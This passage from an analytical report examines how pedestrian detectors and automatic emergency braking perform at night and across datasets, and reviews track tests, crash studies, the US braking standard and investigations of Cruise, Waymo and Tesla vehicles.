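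A study with clearly separated day and night images gives a similar picture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100k, a collection of driving images from the United States. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. These are the shares of adults that six of the detectors missed:

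| Detector | Type | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | general | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| YOLOX | general | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| MGAN | pedestrians only | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| CSP | pedestrians only | 28.6% | 63.4% |
| PRNet | pedestrians only | 34.8% | 72.6% |

All the detectors missed more adults at night, but the general ones, which recognise many kinds of object, did far better than the specialised ones. The training images are a likely reason. The versions of MGAN and CSP that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used were trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, these detectors had been trained on almost no night images. Li and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms, so some of the gap could exist because the general detectors report more boxes.

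Researchers have recorded several datasets for night detection. NightOwls contains 279,000 night images from a vehicle-mounted camera in seven cities in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024) reports separate NightOwls scores for small and partly hidden people. LLVIP pairs visible-light and infrared images, but its cameras look down from raised positions, so results on it are weak evidence of how well a detector would work from a car. For the related task of predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, still found too little night footage to judge existing models, and collected their own from six cities.

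KAIST, another set of paired images, comes from cameras on a moving car. Its standard test has 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time image pairs. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) uses KAIST to test a detector that combines several frames from both cameras to find people in the latest one. The paper reports clear gains for largely hidden people, and notes that most earlier detectors using both cameras ignored the sequence of frames. The 2020 survey also suggests that earlier frames help, since the best method for hidden people on Caltech used them. *Strip-Fusion* also cites earlier work in which detectors relied so heavily on heat in the infrared images that they struggled with a pedestrian in an insulating jacket, even though the person was visible to the ordinary camera.

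### Detectors on unfamiliar datasets

A car will meet streets that its detector never saw in training. Hasan and colleagues imitated this by training detectors on one dataset and testing them on another. These are Cascade R-CNN's log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset:

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | 6.9% | 17.4% (CityPersons) |
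| CityPersons | 11.2% | 36.5% (Caltech) |
| CityPersons | 11.2% | 10.9% (EuroCity Persons) |
| Caltech | 6.2% | 8.8% (CityPersons) |
| Caltech | 6.2% | 8.1% (EuroCity Persons) |

On EuroCity Persons, the gap was widest for people who appear small in the image. The detector trained on that dataset had a miss rate of 12.6% for them, compared with 40.5% for the one trained on CityPersons. The follow-up paper *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) describes this kind of loss as striking because the two datasets are so alike in camera position, resolution and geography.

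But the loss occurs mostly in one direction. The detector trained on EuroCity Persons did as well on CityPersons as the one trained on CityPersons. The EuroCity training set contains about 201,000 people and the CityPersons set about 19,000, so the amount and variety of training data seem to matter more than whether the training and test images come from the same dataset. Hasan and colleagues also trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a large collection of surveillance and street images, and then on EuroCity Persons. This version's miss rate on Caltech was 2.5%, less than half that of the version trained on Caltech.

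A good score on a familiar dataset can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. BGCNet, a specialised detector, had a lower miss rate than Cascade R-CNN on Caltech when both had trained there (4.1% vs. 6.2%), but a higher one on Caltech when both had trained on CityPersons (10.2% vs. 8.8%). Hasan and colleagues blame designs that are tuned too closely to one dataset. Their results for CSP support this less well. Its miss rate on EuroCity Persons was 19.6% after training on CityPersons and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself, so the unfamiliar dataset can't have been the problem.

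### Who detectors miss more often

Children have the clearest disadvantage. Li and colleagues labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults, and the eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of the children and 5.2% of the adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children only 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, but according to Li and colleagues, that study concentrated on older methods with hand-designed features.

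Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look smaller. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. This probably explains much of the gap, but the main results don't compare children and adults of the same height in pixels, which would settle the question. Even if size is the explanation, the car still has to plan for a child who is 11 metres closer than the adult.

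At night, the detectors missed an average of 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. Judging by the percentages, the night images included only 71 children. Faster R-CNN missed 24 of them (34%), but with so few children, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%.

Findings conflict on whether detectors miss people with darker skin more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern as evidence that they do. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed, on average, 30.2% of 2,724 light-skinned people and 29.7% of 789 dark-skinned people. Three of the four general detectors in that study missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

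Li and colleagues criticise the 2019 study for using a single dataset and two general detectors. But their own skin-tone result also comes from a single dataset, BDD100k, because the European datasets showed too few dark-skinned people. BDD100k includes only 119 dark-skinned people at night, when a difference in contrast might matter most. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a disadvantage for either group.

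The detectors' average miss rates for men and women were almost identical by day. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead, using annotated positions of joints such as ankles and elbows. The table shows the average effect of posture on the eight detectors' miss rates at a threshold of 0.25. At that threshold, the detectors missed 22.5% of people overall.

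| Compared groups | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden vs. visible | +21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden vs. visible | +12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden vs. visible | +4.7 |
| Legs straight and together vs. apart or bent | +6.8 |
| Seen from the side vs. from behind | +6.3 |
| Seen from the side vs. from the front | +3.0 |
| At least one elbow strongly bent vs. both fairly straight | −4.9 |

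The side view matters most for safety because people crossing the road in front of a car usually appear side-on. Detectors vary widely around the average. YOLOv12-X, for example, found people seen from the side almost as often as people seen from the front. With nearly 195,000 people in the data, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the size of each effect is more informative. Judged by effect size, hidden legs are by far the biggest problem.

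The detectors found pedestrians with bent elbows more often than others. This group includes people who were holding a phone, carrying a load, pushing a cart or gesturing. The study doesn't separate people with loads from the rest, so the result is only a hint about people who carry things. A large load might still make a person harder to recognise.

Neither study treats wheelchair users or people pushing a bicycle as a separate group. TU Delft's rules may also exclude many wheelchair users from the EuroCity scores, because the program ignores anyone an annotator has tagged as sitting or lying, whether or not the detector finds them.

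### Pedestrians labelled as something else

Li and colleagues counted only boxes labelled "person", so their miss rates can include pedestrians whom a detector found but labelled wrongly. The same is true of the accuracy scores for darkness and blur.

TU Delft's default rules can also hide confusion between pedestrians and riders. The benchmark treats these as neighbouring classes, and a detector normally gets neither credit nor a penalty for confusing them. Researchers can choose a stricter setting that enforces the distinction, but the rankings list only the log-average miss rate for four groups of people.

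A confusion matrix would separate wrong labels from true misses. Suppose ten pedestrians each appear in 100 frames, and a detector labels them "pedestrian" 900 times and "rider" 40 times, and doesn't detect them the other 60 times. Its miss rate is 10%, and the matrix shows that 4 points of that come from wrong labels.

Even this matrix wouldn't give the number of label changes. The same 40 "rider" labels would produce two changes if they came in one unbroken run in the middle of a single person's track, but 80 if each came alone between two "pedestrian" labels. Studying relabelling therefore requires the labels for each person in frame order.

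## How vehicles respond to pedestrians on test tracks and roads

Track tests and crash records measure what the whole vehicle does, but they rarely show why. A car can miss a pedestrian in several frames and still stop in time, or detect them in every frame and brake too late. Carmakers don't normally release the labels their systems assign, and the Tempe crash is still the only case with a published label log.

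### Track tests by day and night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, introduced a night test of pedestrian AEB in 2022. An adult dummy either crosses in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph or walks along the road ahead of a car travelling at 25 or 37 mph. According to Autoblog (2022), IIHS left out the child dummies used in its daytime test because cases involving children are rare at night. The car makes separate runs with high and low beams. IIHS adjusts the score if the car can switch to high beams automatically, according to Design News' *IIHS Flunks Half the Class in Nighttime Collision Avoidance*.

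Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, "superior", and more than half got "basic" or no credit, as The Detroit Bureau reported. In the daytime test, almost half of the systems were rated superior. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes the results by rating, and Design News adds details for the best cars:

| Night rating | What the cars did |
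|---|---|
| Superior | One avoided the dummy in every test; the other three hit it only in the 37 mph test, after slowing substantially |
| Advanced | All hit the dummy at 37 mph; most avoided it in the other tests on high beams but struggled on low beams |
| Basic | Some avoided the dummy at lower speeds, but none in the faster crossing test or the faster parallel test |
| No credit | They barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several tests on either beam |

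These results are from 2022, so they don't cover the newest cars. They show how much headlights matter, since the same car with the same software often avoided the dummy on high beams and hit it on low beams.

The speeds matter because a faster car needs more distance to stop. Suppose half a second passes between the system's decision and full braking, and the car then slows at 9 m/s², roughly what Tempe police measured for the Uber car.

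| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest decision before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 4 m | 0.8 s |
| 25 mph | 13 m | 1.1 s |
| 37 mph | 23 m | 1.4 s |
| 45 mph | 33 m | 1.6 s |

In the crossing test at 25 mph, a dummy walking at 1.4 metres a second is still about 1.6 metres from the point of impact when the system has to decide whether to brake. If the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide would hit the dummy, the dummy is still outside the car's path, so the system has to forecast the crossing from the dummy's movement to avoid hitting it. If a label change erased the dummy's tracking history 0.2 seconds before the decision, the tracker would have only three positions from which to estimate its speed. With the same 20-centimetre measurement error as in the earlier calculation, the typical speed error would be 1.4 metres a second, as large as the walking speed.

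Relabelling could therefore cause a car to fail this test if its AEB system discards an object's tracking history when the label changes, as the Uber system did. The results can't show whether this has ever happened. A dummy walking ahead of the car is in the car's path from the start, so the failures at 37 mph more likely come from late detection or weak braking.

Clothing can also affect how vehicles respond. AAA, the US motoring association, tested four cars by having a robotic adult dummy cross in front of them. According to the AASHTO Journal, AAA called recent improvements promising but found mixed performance when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. IIHS had reported a similar problem in early 2025. In its night tests, which varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting, two of three cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the third avoided it in all but one.

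Reflective strips may break up the outline of a person, or make the image unlike those in the training data. Both explanations concern the class scores, so clothing tests would be a good way to look for label changes. But when a car doesn't brake, an outside observer can't tell whether it labelled the dummy as something harmless, failed to detect it, or detected it correctly and waited too long.

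Euro NCAP, the European consumer test programme, covers more situations. In its crossing tests, the car's speed rises in steps from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour. The programme also includes night tests and a daytime test in which a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars. A car can earn points for slowing down without stopping, so one with a good rating may still have hit some dummies. The points also don't measure how the car's perception system labelled the dummies.

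The newest US results are preliminary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, tested model year 2025 cars in its consumer rating programme. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, and NHTSA used the finding to justify delaying its own automatic emergency braking rule.

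The 2026 IIHS awards also suggest progress. IIHS made its pedestrian requirements stricter for the higher of its two safety awards that year, and 45 vehicles had earned that award by its first count. That number can't be compared directly with the four superior ratings in 2022, because the award combines many tests and the count includes only the winners.

### Crash records in light and darkness

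Every dummy test follows a set procedure that carmakers know in advance, whereas crash records cover collisions in ordinary traffic. To estimate the effect of pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), researchers compare how often cars with and without it hit people.

An IIHS study of roughly 1,500 pedestrian crashes found that AEB reduced such crashes by 27% and those with injuries by 30%. But MotorBiscuit reports that the systems made no significant difference at speeds of 50 mph and above, or in the dark with poor lighting. Autoblog's summary, that they made no difference at night, is too broad because many streets are well lit after dark.

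Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Splitting 1,500 crashes by light and speed leaves some groups small, so random variation could hide a modest benefit. But the result agrees with the track tests, in which many cars failed to brake in the dark.

About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen at night, so if AEB prevented 27% of deaths by day and none by night, total deaths would fall by only about 7%. The true figure could be higher because AEB appears to work at night on lit streets. It could also be lower because deaths may not fall as much as crashes do.

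A larger US study from 2025 found a smaller effect. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. This group is broader than the IIHS study's, and the studies cover different cars and years, so the 27% and 9% estimates aren't directly comparable. Together, they still suggest that AEB probably doesn't prevent most pedestrian crashes.

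Cars with AEB may differ from those without it in other ways, such as having better headlights or more careful owners. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same model with and without the system, but drivers who chose to pay for it may still differ from those who didn't.

Police reports can't be used to study relabelling, because an officer can record the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning, but not how the AEB system had labelled the pedestrian. When AEB prevents a crash, there is usually no report, so police records also can't be used to measure how often a car recovered from a wrong label in time to avoid hitting someone.

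### The US standard for pedestrian braking

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) is the agency's first rule requiring AEB on new light vehicles. It created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers braking for both pedestrians and other vehicles. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

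According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. The rule requires complete avoidance only in its test scenarios, in which the speed rises step by step, so braking from 45 mph need not prevent a collision. In the darkness tests, ambient light at the site, excluding the car's headlights, may not exceed 0.2 lux, about as much as a bright moon gives.

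The standard covers only what the car does. A car passes if it stops before touching the dummy and fails if it touches it, whether the system labels the dummy a pedestrian or a bicycle. This makes sense for a safety rule because it leaves engineers free to choose their methods, but it also means compliance tests won't produce any data on labels.

Carmakers objected soon after NHTSA published the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, but left most of the standard unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, called that decision "disastrous" and challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

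On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The text of NHTSA's press release describes a notice of proposed rulemaking with 60 days for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applied at the end of November 2026. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, correctly describes the change as a proposal. However, the release's title uses the word "extends", and Land Line's *NHTSA* article treats 2031 as the new deadline.

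NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that the technology has progressed more slowly than it expected. If a model can't meet the standard by the deadline, its manufacturer can't certify it and therefore can't sell it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers road users. The group also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated cars, which depend on automatic braking.

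Supporters of a delay can cite the poor test results in low light as evidence that engineers need more time, while opponents can cite them as a reason to require better night performance, since most pedestrian deaths happen at night. A delay would be easier to judge if NHTSA published how many 2025 models failed, at which speeds and by how much.

NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which can also endanger people. The earlier Land Line report mentions a separate investigation of Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints that the trucks braked when there was no obstacle, some stopping completely in a travel lane. Truckers blamed false activations of automatic braking systems on overpass shadows or on guardrails in a curve. False braking gives carmakers a reason to delay hard braking, as it did Uber before the Tempe crash.

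### Cruise and Waymo

Automated cars record far more data than ordinary ones, so their collisions could in principle reveal much more about perception. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

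Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data. Exponent found that the system had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera. The system briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them or the woman herself.

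This is rare public evidence from inside a perception system, and it points to a missing classification rather than relabelling. A person under a car also looks very different from the people in training data, most of whom are standing or walking. The second error, about the type of collision, shows how another part of the system can make a perception failure worse. The missing track would have mattered much less if the car had remained stopped after any contact with a person.

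The collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 was far less severe. A child ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also cited a model of human behaviour in which an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

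At a deceleration of 9 m/s², a car travelling at 17 mph takes 2.8 metres to slow to 6 mph and 1 metre to slow to 14 mph. Hitting the child at 6 mph instead of 14 mph therefore required braking to begin 1.8 metres earlier, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the car had started braking 0.3 seconds later, the time a five-frame vote needs to correct a wrong label, it would have hit the child at about 15 or 16 mph.

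NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. If the car had been traveling at about 16 mph, it would have stopped just short of the child, assuming the child appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. This estimate doesn't depend on the exact deceleration. Driving 1 or 2 mph slower could therefore have prevented the contact without any change in detection.

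All the speeds come from Waymo, which has an interest in how people see the collision. Its statement gives the moment of detection but not the sequence of labels the system assigned. The early braking suggests that any label changes did little harm, though the system could also have braked before it classified the object.

### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

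On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary inquiry, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), and opened an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

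The investigation focuses on what Tesla calls degradation detection. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD detects when its cameras' view becomes too poor and warns the driver in time to respond. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA counted nine crashes, and Jalopnik reports that an update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of them.

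NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers, and wrote that in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". Relabelling could be involved only in the crashes where FSD lost track, and the phrase doesn't identify which those were. It also describes only vehicles ahead, so it doesn't show what FSD recorded for the pedestrian who died.

Tesla told NHTSA about "labeling limitations" in its data, which in context means limitations in how it sorts its crash records, not unstable class labels. NHTSA believes these limitations may have led Tesla to report too few crashes.

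As part of its investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla on 2 July 2026 for more information about FSD's failure to detect and warn in poor visibility, and gave it until 12 August to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). According to Playtech's Romanian article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, NHTSA also asked for everything behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the reasons why Tesla changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla stopped using radar in new cars in 2021, but the article notes that the document isn't public and that its title alone proves nothing.

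The answers may include detailed perception data, such as label changes, but probably no one outside Tesla and NHTSA will see it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that the investigation page had 55 documents, and nearly all were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### What fleet crash rates measure

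Individual collisions can't show how often a system fails, and some can't yet be interpreted. The October 2026 death in Vallejo, California, for example, remains unresolved, so it isn't evidence for or against a system's ability to detect pedestrians.

Waymo has published the most detailed crash rates. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The paper was peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it, and the human figures depend on assumptions about how many minor crashes are not reported to the police.

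The 56.7 million miles are enough to study injuries but too few to study deaths. In 2021, US drivers killed about 7,300 pedestrians over roughly 3.1 trillion miles, or one for every 430 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over 56.7 million miles is 0.13, so a fleet no safer than ordinary drivers would most likely have none. City streets have more pedestrians than the national average, which raises the expected number, but also slower traffic, which lowers it.

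Crash rates don't measure how stable a perception system's labels are. Cars could relabel pedestrians every few seconds and still rarely hit one, as long as they kept each person's tracking history and slowed down for unclassified objects. A car with steady labels could still drive too fast past a school. US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. The public reports include details such as speed, lighting and what the car hit, but not how the system labeled the object in the seconds before impact.
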